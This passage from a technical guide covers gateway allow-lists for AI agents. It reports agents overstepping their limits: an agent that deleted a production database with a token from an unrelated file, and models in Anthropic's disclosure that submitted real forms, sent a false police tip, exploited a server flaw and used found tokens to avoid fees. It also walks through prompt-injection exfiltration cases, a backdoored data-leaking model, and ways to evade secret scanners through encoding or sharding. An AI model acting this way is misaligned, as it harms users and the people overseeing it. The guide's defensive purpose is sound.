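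The opposite case, a GET that changes something, is more dangerous because a read-only preset lets it through. The HTTP standard gives the example of web-editing software that puts the action in the query string, as in `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the owner of such a page to disable the action for GET and other safe methods, since crawlers and similar programs request every link they find. An agent exploring a site may also request every link it finds.

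Listing particular GET paths therefore protects the administrator more than allowing GET everywhere. A rule can also include a condition on the query string, so that it allows `page?do=view` but not `page?do=delete`. The triage agent's GET rules cover only requests for issues and source files, which GitHub documents as reads.

Some services treat a POST with a header such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override: DELETE` as a DELETE, so the gateway should remove such headers or refuse requests that contain them.

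### The QUERY method

The IETF published QUERY, the safe method for searches with a body, as a Proposed Standard in RFC 10008 on 15 June 2026. It is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). Few programs support it so far. InfoQ reports that a widely used Rust library has finished adding support and that several other projects, including .NET, are discussing it. InfoQ expects adoption to take years.

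For now, a rule that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS blocks few useful requests by refusing QUERY. As services adopt QUERY, administrators will want to add it to their read-only rules. This would give the agent more room to send data out in a request that counts as a read, because a QUERY request can have a large body, while the standard gives the body of a GET request no meaning.

As with GET, the gateway depends on the service to keep QUERY requests read-only. The specification's examples include SQL, a database language that can delete data as well as read it. A service that accepted SQL in a QUERY request would have to reject deletions itself, because the gateway's rule covers only the method and path.

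The server may also assign a URL to the search and let the client repeat the search by sending a GET to that URL. If the URL's path isn't on the allow-list, the gateway blocks the GET, but the agent can still resend the original QUERY.

The HTTP QUERY method could eventually make GraphQL easier to control. If a service accepted GraphQL reads as QUERY requests and rejected any mutation sent that way, a gateway could use the method to allow reads and block writes. GitHub's documentation still specifies POST for both.

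### Rules that read the body

A gateway can cover these APIs with body-aware rules, which parse the request body before deciding. NVIDIA's schema for OpenShell has such rules for GraphQL, MCP and other JSON-RPC services. For the triage agent, the administrator could add this entry under "endpoints", next to the one with the REST rules:

```
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        path: /graphql
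        protocol: graphql
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              operation_type: query
              fields: [repository]
          - allow:
              operation_type: mutation
              fields: [addComment]
```

The "fields" are GraphQL root fields, the outermost names in the text, such as "repository" and "deleteIssueComment" in the examples at the start. OpenShell reads the body, identifies the operation type and root fields, and compares them with the rules. An allow rule matches only if it lists every root field in the request, while a deny rule matches if it lists any of them. A mutation that posts one comment and deletes another fails because no rule lists "deleteIssueComment".

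This entry is still looser than the REST rules. The repository name is an argument of the "repository" field, and OpenShell's GraphQL rules don't check arguments, so the agent could read any repository that the token can reach. "addComment" takes an issue ID, which could be for an issue in mallory/notes. The REST path contains acme/widgets, so a path rule can limit the agent to that repository. For this agent, it is better to leave /graphql closed and send REST requests with curl or gh's "api" command.

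A rule can also match the operation's name, but this offers little security because the client chooses the name. NVIDIA's examples include a rule that denies mutations whose names begin with "Admin", which an agent could evade by renaming the mutation. Matching names is useful only alongside a list of root fields, which the service defines.

OpenShell's presets mean different things for different protocols:

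| Preset | REST | GraphQL | WebSocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Queries | Opening request only |
| read-write | Also POST, PUT and PATCH | Queries and mutations | Opening request and client text messages |
| full | Every method | Every type of operation | Opening request and client text messages |

The "read-write" preset excludes DELETE for REST APIs but includes every mutation for GraphQL APIs, so an agent using it with GraphQL can delete anything its token allows it to delete. OpenShell rejects presets for MCP and other JSON-RPC services because "HTTP method/path presets cannot authorize JSON-RPC safely".

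Some GraphQL services store common queries in advance, as **persisted queries**, and the client sends only a hash, a short code that identifies the stored text. The gateway can't tell from the hash what the query does, so OpenShell refuses these requests by default. The administrator can register a hash with its query's operation type and root fields. These entries must be correct, because OpenShell doesn't have the stored text to check them against.

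**MCP tools.** The administrator lists the JSON-RPC methods that the agent may use and, for tool calls, the names of the tools:

```
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: initialize
          - allow:
              method: notifications/initialized
          - allow:
              method: tools/list
          - allow:
              method: tools/call
              tool: add_issue_comment
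```

The agent can now connect, ask which tools exist and call one of them. These rules suit servers that follow the older versions of MCP. The July specification drops the initialize step and adds the server/discover method. If a server moves to that specification, its administrator has to allow server/discover, or the agent may be unable to connect.

OpenShell refuses to load an MCP policy that combines a rule for particular tools with a rule that allows all tool calls. This prevents a broad rule from overriding a narrow one, which can happen in Docker.

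**Batches.** When a JSON-RPC request contains several calls, OpenShell checks each one and refuses the whole batch if any call fails the check. This also blocks the permitted calls, but the agent can resend them without the ones that failed.

**Large bodies.** To parse a body, the gateway has to hold it in memory. OpenShell holds up to 65,536 bytes by default for each of the three protocols, and the administrator can raise the limit. GitHub accepts comments of up to 65,536 characters, so the longest comment wouldn't fit in a GraphQL request under the default. A gateway must not forward a body over the limit after checking only the first part, or an agent could put a forbidden operation at the end.

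A gateway that reads the body may also interpret a request differently from the service, as OpenShell did with paths. For instance, a JSON message can contain the "name" field twice, first with the value "add_issue_comment" and then with "merge_pull_request". Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The gateway should refuse such a message or forward a version rebuilt from the values it parsed.

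Products differ in what the agent learns about forbidden tools. OpenShell checks the agent's messages to the server but doesn't parse the replies, so the agent receives the server's full list of tools. agentgateway removes forbidden tools from that list. If the agent calls one anyway, agentgateway answers "Unknown tool", in the form that MCP uses for ordinary errors. Posta argues that clients handle this better than a bare status 403, which often makes them drop the connection.

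A gateway that shortens the list of tools shown to an agent still needs to check each call, because a planted instruction can name a tool that isn't on the list. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a gateway from the security company Tuskira that does both. Each agent sends a key and the name of a profile that lists its permitted tools. By default, keys aren't tied to profiles, and the caller can name any profile in a header. Unless an administrator ties them together, an agent can therefore choose which profile the gateway uses to check its calls.

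### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, a single API call removed the database and the backups stored with it, and the episode took nine seconds.

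The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Notebookcheck reports that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which stores an application's data. It needed a credential for this and took a token from a file that had nothing to do with its task. Somebody had created that token to manage custom domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation.

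Railway's account confirms the central point. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the command, which is equivalent to this request, with the token and most of the ID removed:

```
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer [token]

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

Neither account mentions a gateway. If the agent had been running behind one, with no other route to the network, the result would have depended on the rules for Railway's host:

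| Rules for backboard.railway.app | The volumeDelete request | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Host not on the list | Refuse | The agent can't use Railway's API |
| Host allowed | Allow | None |
| GET on every path | Refuse | The agent can't send queries by POST |
| POST on /graphql/v2 | Allow | None |
| GraphQL queries only | Refuse | The agent can read but not change anything |
| GraphQL queries, and mutations for custom domains | Refuse | The agent can also manage domains |
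| GraphQL queries, and volumeDelete | Allow | The agent can also delete test volumes |

If the agent's task didn't involve Railway's API, a list of allowed hosts would have stopped the deletion. If it did, an ordinary path rule couldn't have distinguished the deletion from harmless requests, because they all used the same method and path. Only the rules that read the request body stop the deletion and keep the API usable. The sixth row matches what the token was created for.

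Credential injection might also have helped, but only if the gateway overwrote the Authorization header, replacing the token the agent had found.

Railway could also have limited the damage. Abdelwahab explains that it offers tokens restricted to a single project or environment, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, while the API deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to API deletions.

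Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the backups, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April.

### The right operation on the wrong object

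The last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Suppose the agent's job includes deleting old test volumes, so the administrator allows volumeDelete. The request to delete a test volume differs from the one that destroyed PocketOS's database only in the volume's ID, and OpenShell's GraphQL rules don't check that ID.

People make this mistake too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user describes finding two volumes attached to one database on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The user resolved the conflict by deleting one with volumeDelete, which was the correct operation for the task, but that volume turned out to hold the production data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent.

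The same gap exists for MCP. NVIDIA states that OpenShell can't yet match a tool's arguments, so an agent can call a permitted tool with any arguments. This matters most for tools that do many things. For example, if a tool runs whatever SQL the agent writes, allowing it by name allows deletions as well as searches. A fixed set of tools limits which operations an agent can perform, but the agent can still use a permitted one on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore claims too much when he writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because Railway's own MCP server has a fixed set of tools.

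A rule based on method and path cannot check the important detail of a REST request when that detail is in the body. An agent that handles refunds through Stripe sends a POST request to /v1/refunds, with the payment to refund and the amount in the body. The rule that lets it refund $20 to a customer with a damaged parcel also lets it refund $2,000 to any other customer who once paid at least that much.

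Some gateways can check such details. agentgateway's rules can refer to a tool's arguments and the caller's identity, so an administrator could cap refunds at $50 or limit the agent's comments to one repository. These rules work well for limits that are easy to state in advance, but less well when the right answer depends on the case, as with the first payment to a new recipient in Kodathala's banking test.

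A volume's ID doesn't show whether a business depends on it, so the gateway would need a list of protected volumes, and somebody would have to update the list whenever the company created another. Railway already records which environment each volume belongs to. If the agent's token were limited to the staging environment, the agent could delete test volumes, but Railway would refuse the same request for a production volume.

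## Data and instructions that pass through permitted requests

Even a rule that reads the body can't do much to prevent harm from an operation the agent is supposed to perform, because the harm comes from what the agent sends, who receives it or how often the agent sends it. For example, the triage agent has to post comments on issues in acme/widgets. If a comment contains a password, or the agent posts the same question on 400 issues in an afternoon, every request still matches the rule.

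### How much data fits in a URL

A GET request sends data as well as retrieving it, because the client chooses the text of the path and query string, and the receiving server can keep both. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual for a tool that Claude models use to read web pages, warns customers that a site's publisher may retain any parameters in the URL.

Suppose an agent may send GET requests to a server whose logs an attacker can read. Letters, digits, hyphens and underscores need no percent-encoding in a URL, which gives 64 different characters. Each can represent 6 bits, because 2 to the power of 6 is 64. With URLs of 2,000 characters, the capacity is:

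```
2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes per request
1,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,500 bytes per request ≈ 670 requests
```

The true number is slightly higher because the host name takes up part of each URL. It would fall to about 170 if the server accepted URLs of 8,000 characters, the minimum that the HTTP standard recommends supporting. A short script can send 670 requests within minutes, and a stolen 40-character API key fits in one. The gateway's log would list all of these requests as reads.

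The triage agent's GET requests are a poor channel for an attacker because they all go to GitHub, which doesn't show outsiders what the agent requests. Tighter patterns would also reduce how much data each request can carry. The rule for reading issues ends in an asterisk and doesn't restrict the query string, so the agent can add its own text to the URL. If the gateway accepted only the numbers of 1,024 existing issues, with no query string, the choice of issue would carry just 10 bits per request. Sending a megabyte would then take 800,000 requests.

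A GET-only rule is much better at preventing changes than leaks. Willison describes an attack from January 2026 that leaked data through a GET request.

### Comments and other free text

The longest comment that GitHub accepts holds about 49,000 bytes at 6 bits per character, so 21 comments could carry a megabyte. If the repository is public, an attacker can read the comments in a browser without running a server.

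A comment can also do harm without containing a secret. The agent might tell a user to run a command that deletes their files, or promise a fix that nobody has planned. Most write operations have a similar free-text field, such as the description of a payment, the title of a calendar event or the message attached to a code change.

A gateway that reads request bodies could allow only comments from a fixed list. The triage agent mostly asks for missing details and points out duplicates, so the administrator could write 16 standard comments and have the gateway refuse anything else. Each comment would then carry 4 bits, plus whatever the choice of issue carries. The agent could no longer answer unusual questions, which may be acceptable for triage but would make most writing agents useless.

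### Services that pass data on

The path of a request names the resource that the agent changes, but other people and programs may receive the change. GitHub emails new comments to people who follow an issue, and it can also send them to a webhook, an address to which a service automatically reports events. A company might use a webhook to copy every new comment into a chat channel that includes outside contractors. If a maintainer later deletes a comment that contains a password, GitHub can't retrieve the copies in email and chat.

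Some recipients act on what they receive. Many projects run a bot that merges a pull request when someone comments with a command such as "/merge". The gateway would refuse the triage agent's PUT request to the merge endpoint but forward its "/merge" comment, and the bot would then merge the code with the bot's own credential. This works only if the bot accepts commands from the agent's account. Before allowing comments, the administrator should find out which webhooks and bots read them, and exclude the agent's account from any list of accounts that may give commands.

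Package registries, from which developers download shared code, can spread an upload even further. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a Claude model published a Python package during a cybersecurity test. A security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware ran the code, which then stole credentials and reached more of the company's systems. A gateway would have handled only one upload to one host. A GET-only rule for the registry would have blocked that upload while still letting the agent install packages.

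### Instructions that arrive in responses

When the triage agent reads issue 1347, GitHub's response contains whatever the issue's author wrote. The method and path rules apply only to the request, so the gateway passes on the response, including any instructions in it. The administrator can't remove this risk by tightening the path rules, because the agent's job is to read issues written by strangers.

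People may not notice such instructions even when they look at the same page. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents. An online guide to connecting with an Oracle product contained instructions in type one pixel high. Google's Gemini model followed them, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

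The agent may pick up injected instructions without even opening a page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting instructions in the titles, metadata and snippets from which software builds link previews. In 480 runs with an agent that used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, the agent sent out sensitive data about 89% of the time, even though its final answer to the user could look harmless. Larger and newer models probably resist more of these attempts, so the 89% is a poor guide to their behaviour. But whatever the model's size, any software that fetches previews automatically will bring in text that nobody asked for.

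Defences in the prompt gave limited protection in these tests. Lan and colleagues found that domain allow-lists and checks on redirect chains were considerably more effective. With an allow-list in place, the remaining risk is largely abuse of the hosts on it.

### Uploads to somebody else's account

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of abuse on Anthropic's own service. Claude can run code in a sandbox, which had network access by default on certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. The default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of hosts. Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, reports that the list also included Anthropic's API.

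Rehberger put instructions in a document and had Claude summarize it. Claude collected text from one of the user's earlier conversations and uploaded it to Rehberger's account through Anthropic's API. The attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until he found a version that it followed. A single upload could hold 30 MB, which would take 20,000 GET requests at 1,500 bytes each.

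This theft can't be detected from the host or path, because both are the same whichever account receives the file, and only the credential differs. A gateway that permitted uploads to this API would have forwarded the request, just as the list of hosts allowed it.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. On 30 October the company reversed this decision, confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Anthropic had already warned of the general risk in its documentation and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. As a technical fix, Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

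The same gap appeared in another Anthropic product less than three months later. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. The victim gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploads a file with hidden instructions. Willison (2026) explains that Cowork also limited outbound traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's API. The agent uploaded the confidential files to the attacker's account through that API. Any changes Anthropic had made since October did not stop Cowork from uploading files with someone else's API key.

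### Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026

Agents also misuse permitted requests when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or fee, and getting around limits in a fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal effect.

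Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions in one evaluation to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It also reports that an unreleased research model submitted a real government form instead of filling in a practice copy, because the copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.

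The most serious submission was a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

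The model sent the tip on 18 July. The department flagged it as spam and didn't forward it to its crime centre. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A gateway would have logged a POST request to a police website on 18 July, but someone would still have had to look for it.

In the other cases, the models were looking for another way to finish a task. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculation there. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query data that the public normally pays for. In a separate case, it avoided a state agency's fee by using a token that the agency's dashboard gives to any visitor. Several models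 also used URL-shortening services to get around length limits in their fetch tools. A GET-only rule would have allowed this, but a list of permitted hosts could have blocked it.

If all these requests had gone through a gateway that allowed only GET, the results would probably have been mixed:

| Case | Effect of a GET-only rule |
|---|---|
| Uploads to another Anthropic account | Blocks them, but also blocks ordinary calls to Claude through the same API |
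| Antigravity's visit to a malicious site | None, because a browser opens a page with GET |
| False police tip and other unwanted forms | Almost certainly blocks them, because forms that submit information normally use POST |
| Commands on the university's server | Blocks them only if the script needed POST |
| Data behind a token or fee | Probably none, because the models were reading data |

For an agent that only has to read the web, the rule would have prevented the police tip while barely limiting its work. Path rules could have done more on the university's server. If the administrator had listed only the analysis tool's path, the gateway would have refused requests to a script at a different path.

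Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Previously the cutoff covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. It has also added measures that detect and block these actions. In a test, the measures stopped every reported case, which is encouraging but is little evidence that they would stop behaviour Anthropic hasn't yet found. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

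### Scanning requests for secrets

A gateway that decrypts traffic can search each request for things that shouldn't leave, such as the prefix of a GitHub token, a card number or the name of an unreleased product. This catches accidents well, such as the triage agent copying a log that contains a key into a comment, because the key will be in plain text.

Scanning is much weaker against an attacker, who can tell the agent to encode the data first. In Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, "password" becomes "cGFzc3dvcmQ=". A scanner can decode Base64 and a few other standard formats, but it can't try every possible code, and a language model can follow instructions for a code the attacker has just invented. If the agent encrypts the data, the scanner can't recognize its contents.

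A gateway that refuses random-looking text in order to block encrypted data could also block legitimate bug reports, which are full of commit identifiers, memory addresses and checksums. An attacker could also evade the check by having the agent encode the data as ordinary words.

An agent may also split a secret across several requests to avoid detection, a technique that Lan and colleagues tested and call sharded exfiltration. A scanner that examines each request separately may find only harmless fragments. To detect the secret, it would have to store earlier requests and identify which pieces belong together.

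Lan and colleagues also report that safety checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Those checks looked at the answer shown to the user, so they had little chance of finding data that left in a separate request. The result is a good reason to inspect outbound traffic at the gateway, but it doesn't measure how well such inspection works.

### Limits on size and rate

Limits on size and rate don't depend on recognizing the data. The following table uses the same 6 bits per character and assumes that the gateway allows one request a minute:

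| Largest permitted request | Bytes it can carry | Requests for 1 MB | Time for 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL of 250 characters | About 190 | About 5,300 | Almost 4 days |
| URL of 2,000 characters | 1,500 | About 670 | 11 hours |
| Comment of 1,000 characters | 750 | About 1,330 | 22 hours |
| Comment of 65,536 characters | About 49,000 | 21 | 21 minutes |
| Upload of 30 MB | 30,000,000 | 1 | 1 minute |

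Comments can contain more than 64 different characters, so their real capacity is somewhat higher. The comparison still shows that a strict limit on URLs achieves little if the agent is also allowed to upload large files.

The gateway can limit the size of a body without parsing it. Most requests include the body's length in a header, and the gateway can count the bytes as they arrive for those that don't. For the triage agent, 1,000 characters is enough for almost any useful comment. The gateway can also limit how often the agent comments. At 20 comments an hour, a confused agent would need 20 hours to bother the followers of 400 issues, and a maintainer would probably stop it long before then.

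These limits protect large collections of data, such as source code and customer records, but not a password or key, which fits into a single request in every row of the table. Limits strict enough to stop a 40-character key would also stop most legitimate comments.

Anthropic's web fetch tool limits URLs to 250 characters and lets developers set a maximum number of fetches, though there is no maximum by default. A stronger restriction is that Claude can fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search or fetch results. If a planted instruction tells Claude to append the user's data to a URL and visit it, the tool rejects the request because the resulting URL is new.

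Willison admired this design but reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a loophole in it. The weak point of any such rule is the source of its approved addresses. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude can follow links from pages it has already fetched, and an attacker may have written those pages. The manual warns of "residual risk".

A gateway in front of the developer's sandbox wouldn't help with this tool, because Anthropic's servers fetch the pages. For requests that do pass through it, the gateway could apply a similar rule by remembering the links in earlier responses, but links that an attacker supplied would cause the same problem.

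### Replacing the agent's credential

Scanning and size limits would be clumsy defenses against Rehberger's attack, since the file could contain anything and the user might have good reasons to upload it. A gateway can stop the attack by replacing the agent's credential with the user's own. The upload still succeeds, but the file goes to the user's account, where the attacker can't read it. This has the same effect as the restriction Rehberger proposed.

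Overwriting the Authorization header isn't enough for Anthropic's API, which reads the key from the x-api-key header. Some services also accept a key in the query string or the body. The administrator should remove every credential the gateway didn't add, then confirm with a second test account that nothing arrives there.

Removing unknown credentials might also have stopped Mythos 5 from using the tokens it found in the map's settings file. It wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because the form didn't require an account. It also doesn't help with a public comment, which anyone can read no matter which account posts it.

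### Keeping secrets away from untrusted text

Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that may be hostile and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The triage agent has to read strangers' issues and post replies, so the administrator can only remove its access to private data.

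If acme/widgets is public and the gateway holds the token, the agent can read almost nothing that an attacker couldn't. Suppose the administrator then adds a GET rule for the company's private repository, so that the agent can check whether the developers already know about a bug. Although the new rule permits only reading and the old rule permits only commenting, a planted instruction can now get the agent to copy private text into a public comment. The gateway checks each request separately and allows both because each matches a rule.

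The administrator has to check the whole allow-list for paths that return private data, paths that return text from strangers, and paths that write data outsiders can read. If the list contains all three, two agents may be safer than one. The first reads public issues and posts comments. The second has access to the private repository but can't post anything, and it answers only "known" or "new" when the first agent gives it an issue number.

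This arrangement can still leak a little data, because the second agent has to read the public issue to compare it with the private ones. An instruction planted in the public issue could make the agent encode a secret in its answers. Each answer carries one bit, so a 40-character key at 6 bits per character would take 240 answers. That is far slower than posting the key in a single comment, and a run of wrong answers might attract attention.

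A gateway could also change a single agent's permissions during a task, as *Avalon-M1*'s sandboxes already do when they move to a stricter policy after setup. The gateway could withdraw permission to comment as soon as the agent reads a private path, and restore it only when a new session begins without the earlier text. If it restored permission within the same session, the private data would still be in the model's context, and the agent could include it in its next comment.

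Separation is designed for hostile instructions that come from something the agent reads, but an attacker can also train them into the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies an attacker who trains an open model to steal data and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. When a trigger occurs, the model retrieves the user's stored information and sends it out in requests that resemble ordinary searches. The attacker's server poses as a search or documentation service and returns responses that guide the model's next step. The paper notes that strict allow-lists for an agent's connections reduce the exposure, but many people who run open models themselves don't have such lists. An administrator should assume that a model of uncertain origin may be hostile even when every document it reads is trustworthy, and should keep private data away from it unless it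 cannot send that data to an outsider.

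## Writing an allow-list and keeping it correct

The triage agent needs only four rules because its job is small. An agent that does a developer's ordinary work on GitHub needs many more. In 2026 an OpenShell user wanted to keep agents away from about 10 administrative endpoints, including those for branch protection, organization settings and pull request approvals. The user reported needing more than 60 allow rules to do this, one for each thing a developer might legitimately do, though another team might need far fewer or far more. The user also complained that the policy blocked every new GitHub endpoint until somebody wrote a rule for it, so agents' workflows broke with no obvious cause.

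Teleport, which controls access to servers, was harder still because its web API has hundreds of routes that change with every release. The user could either maintain a long allow-list that broke at each upgrade or let the traffic through uninspected.

The user asked for deny rules, which would let an administrator allow everything except a few named endpoints. NVIDIA's current schema for OpenShell includes them. They can reduce about 60 rules to one preset and 10 deny rules, but the shorter policy is looser because it permits everything GitHub offers except those 10 endpoints, rather than only what developers do.

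### When the service adds endpoints

Suppose a ticketing service adds 20 endpoints overnight, 12 that read data and 8 that write it. Three of the write endpoints are dangerous: one deletes tickets in bulk, one sends customer records to an outside address, and one creates API keys.

| Policy | Dangerous endpoints open (of 3) | Harmless endpoints blocked (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 0 | 17 |
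| Broad access with a deny-list | 3 | 0 |
| GET on every path, each write listed | 0 | 5 |

Blocking the 17 harmless new endpoints doesn't interrupt the agent's existing work, because the old endpoints are still on the allow-list. It causes problems when the agent's software is updated and begins calling the new ones. Under the deny-list, the three dangerous endpoints stay open until somebody reads the service's release notes, which could take a month.

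The policy in the last row is a reasonable compromise for a service whose GET requests really are read-only and return nothing the agent shouldn't read.

A deny-list is defensible when the agent's token can't do serious damage, when people can undo the agent's mistakes, or when the realistic alternative is no inspection, as with Teleport. An agent that runs unattended, reads strangers' text or can reach irreversible operations should have an allow-list. The triage agent runs unattended and reads strangers' text, so it should have one, and its list is short anyway.

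StepSecurity, whose Harden-Runner product restricts network access during automated software builds, added a deny-list of hosts because, it says, many customers' workflows stay in log-only mode for months. It says few teams want to be responsible for the builds that an allow-list would break. The company gives no figures and is promoting a feature, but its argument is sound, since a short, enforced deny-list protects more than an allow-list that only writes to a log.

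Deny rules are also useful inside a broad permission. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* have presets that open common package registries, and an administrator can place deny rules ahead of them. An agent asked to fix a bug in a published package could cheat by downloading the version that contains the fix. A deny rule can block that package and leave the rest of the registry open for legitimate use.

### Starting from the service's documentation

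Many services publish an OpenAPI description, a file that lists their paths and the methods each path accepts. A script can turn every entry into a candidate rule by replacing parameters such as {issue_number} with wildcards. The administrator then deletes the rules that the agent doesn't need. For the repository part of GitHub's API, this means reviewing 209 operations to keep a handful. The paths will be spelled correctly, but the administrator still has to work out which operations the job requires.

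The description may also be out of date. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026) proposes checking this by sending an OPTIONS request to each documented path and comparing the methods in the server's "Allow" header with those in the description. Extra methods may belong to debugging, unfinished or retired endpoints that outsiders were never meant to reach. An allow-list built from the description blocks requests that use these methods, but a deny-list built from it lets them through because the description omits them. The test covers only documented paths, and servers don't have to send the header.

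*AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which each application supplies a function that translates an API call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. For calls the function doesn't cover, the paper suggests requiring very broad permissions. Most agents won't have these, so the effect is similar to default deny.

### Recording what the agent does

An administrator can also let the agent work in OpenShell's audit mode and build the list from the logged violations. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode and says it is a common mistake to enforce rules without auditing them first. For the triage agent, the administrator could apply the read-only preset to api.github.com in audit mode. OpenShell would then log each comment the agent posts as a violation, with its method and path, and the administrator could decide whether to add an allow rule for it.

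Audit mode logs those violations but doesn't block them, so the agent could still delete the repository during the recording. It is safer to make the recording on a copy of the repository, with a token that has no rights elsewhere.

A recording leaves out whatever the agent didn't happen to need. Suppose the maintainers ask the agent to lock an abusive discussion about once every 60 days, at random times. The chance that a recording contains no such request falls with its length:

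```
14 days:   e^(-14/60)  = 0.79
60 days:   e^(-60/60)  = 0.37
180 days:  e^(-180/60) = 0.05
```

A two-week recording would probably miss the lock request, and the administrator would need half a year to be 95% sure of catching one.

Recordings also include past mistakes and unnecessary calls. If the agent once deleted a comment in error, that DELETE becomes a candidate rule too. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives policies for an agent's tool calls from a staging period in which people use the agent normally, and assumes that nothing misleading happens during that period. The system can send rare inputs to IT staff for review or ignore those below a minimum frequency. A frequency threshold can't distinguish one mistaken deletion from one necessary lock, so somebody who knows the job has to do the review.

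AgentGuardian also learns the order of tool calls and treats a step as invalid if it never directly followed the previous step during staging. This could stop an agent from posting a public comment right after reading a private repository. The agent might get around this by reading an ordinary issue in between, since both of those transitions could have occurred during staging.

Somebody also has to turn the recorded paths into patterns. Comments on issues 1347, 1351 and 1360 of acme/widgets could fit a rule for that repository or a rule for every repository that acme owns. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) encountered this ambiguity when it used a language model to reconstruct access rules from logs. In five trials on a general IT data set, the model recovered seven to nine of the nine known rules, and its policies wrongly granted at most 0.8% of the test requests that should have been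 refused. A simpler method, seed-and-generalize, recovered two to six rules and wrongly granted 5% to 15% of those requests. On a financial data set, which also had nine known rules, the model recovered only five in its worst trial.

One of the model's errors shows a limit of any log. Fifty-four permitted requests fitted both the true rule and a broader one, and nothing in the log could distinguish the two. The trials were also easier than real use in one respect, because even the rarest rule had at least six examples. In real use, a need may never appear in the log, and then no method can recover it from there.

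### Asking a model to write the rules

Language models can also write a policy from a description in ordinary words. The usual danger is a policy that loads without errors but permits too much. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote rules in the policy language Rego in a single attempt. Of the policies that were supposed to deny something, 62.5% were wrong. Some only set the default to "not allowed" and had no active deny rule, so they failed to prohibit the action. The model also left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. In one kind of error, the policy gave any nurse the access meant for "the assigned nurse."

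A model asked to let the triage agent "edit its own comments" could easily make the same error by allowing PATCH on every comment. These figures describe the simplest way of using a model, a single attempt, which the paper used as a baseline for a more careful method.

A policy can load without errors and still allow the wrong requests. In *Reparo* (2026), models generated policies from the contents of software repositories and repaired them with a validator's help. After repair, the validator accepted 99% to 100% of the policies. Reparo therefore measured separately whether the policies made the correct decisions on a set of test requests.

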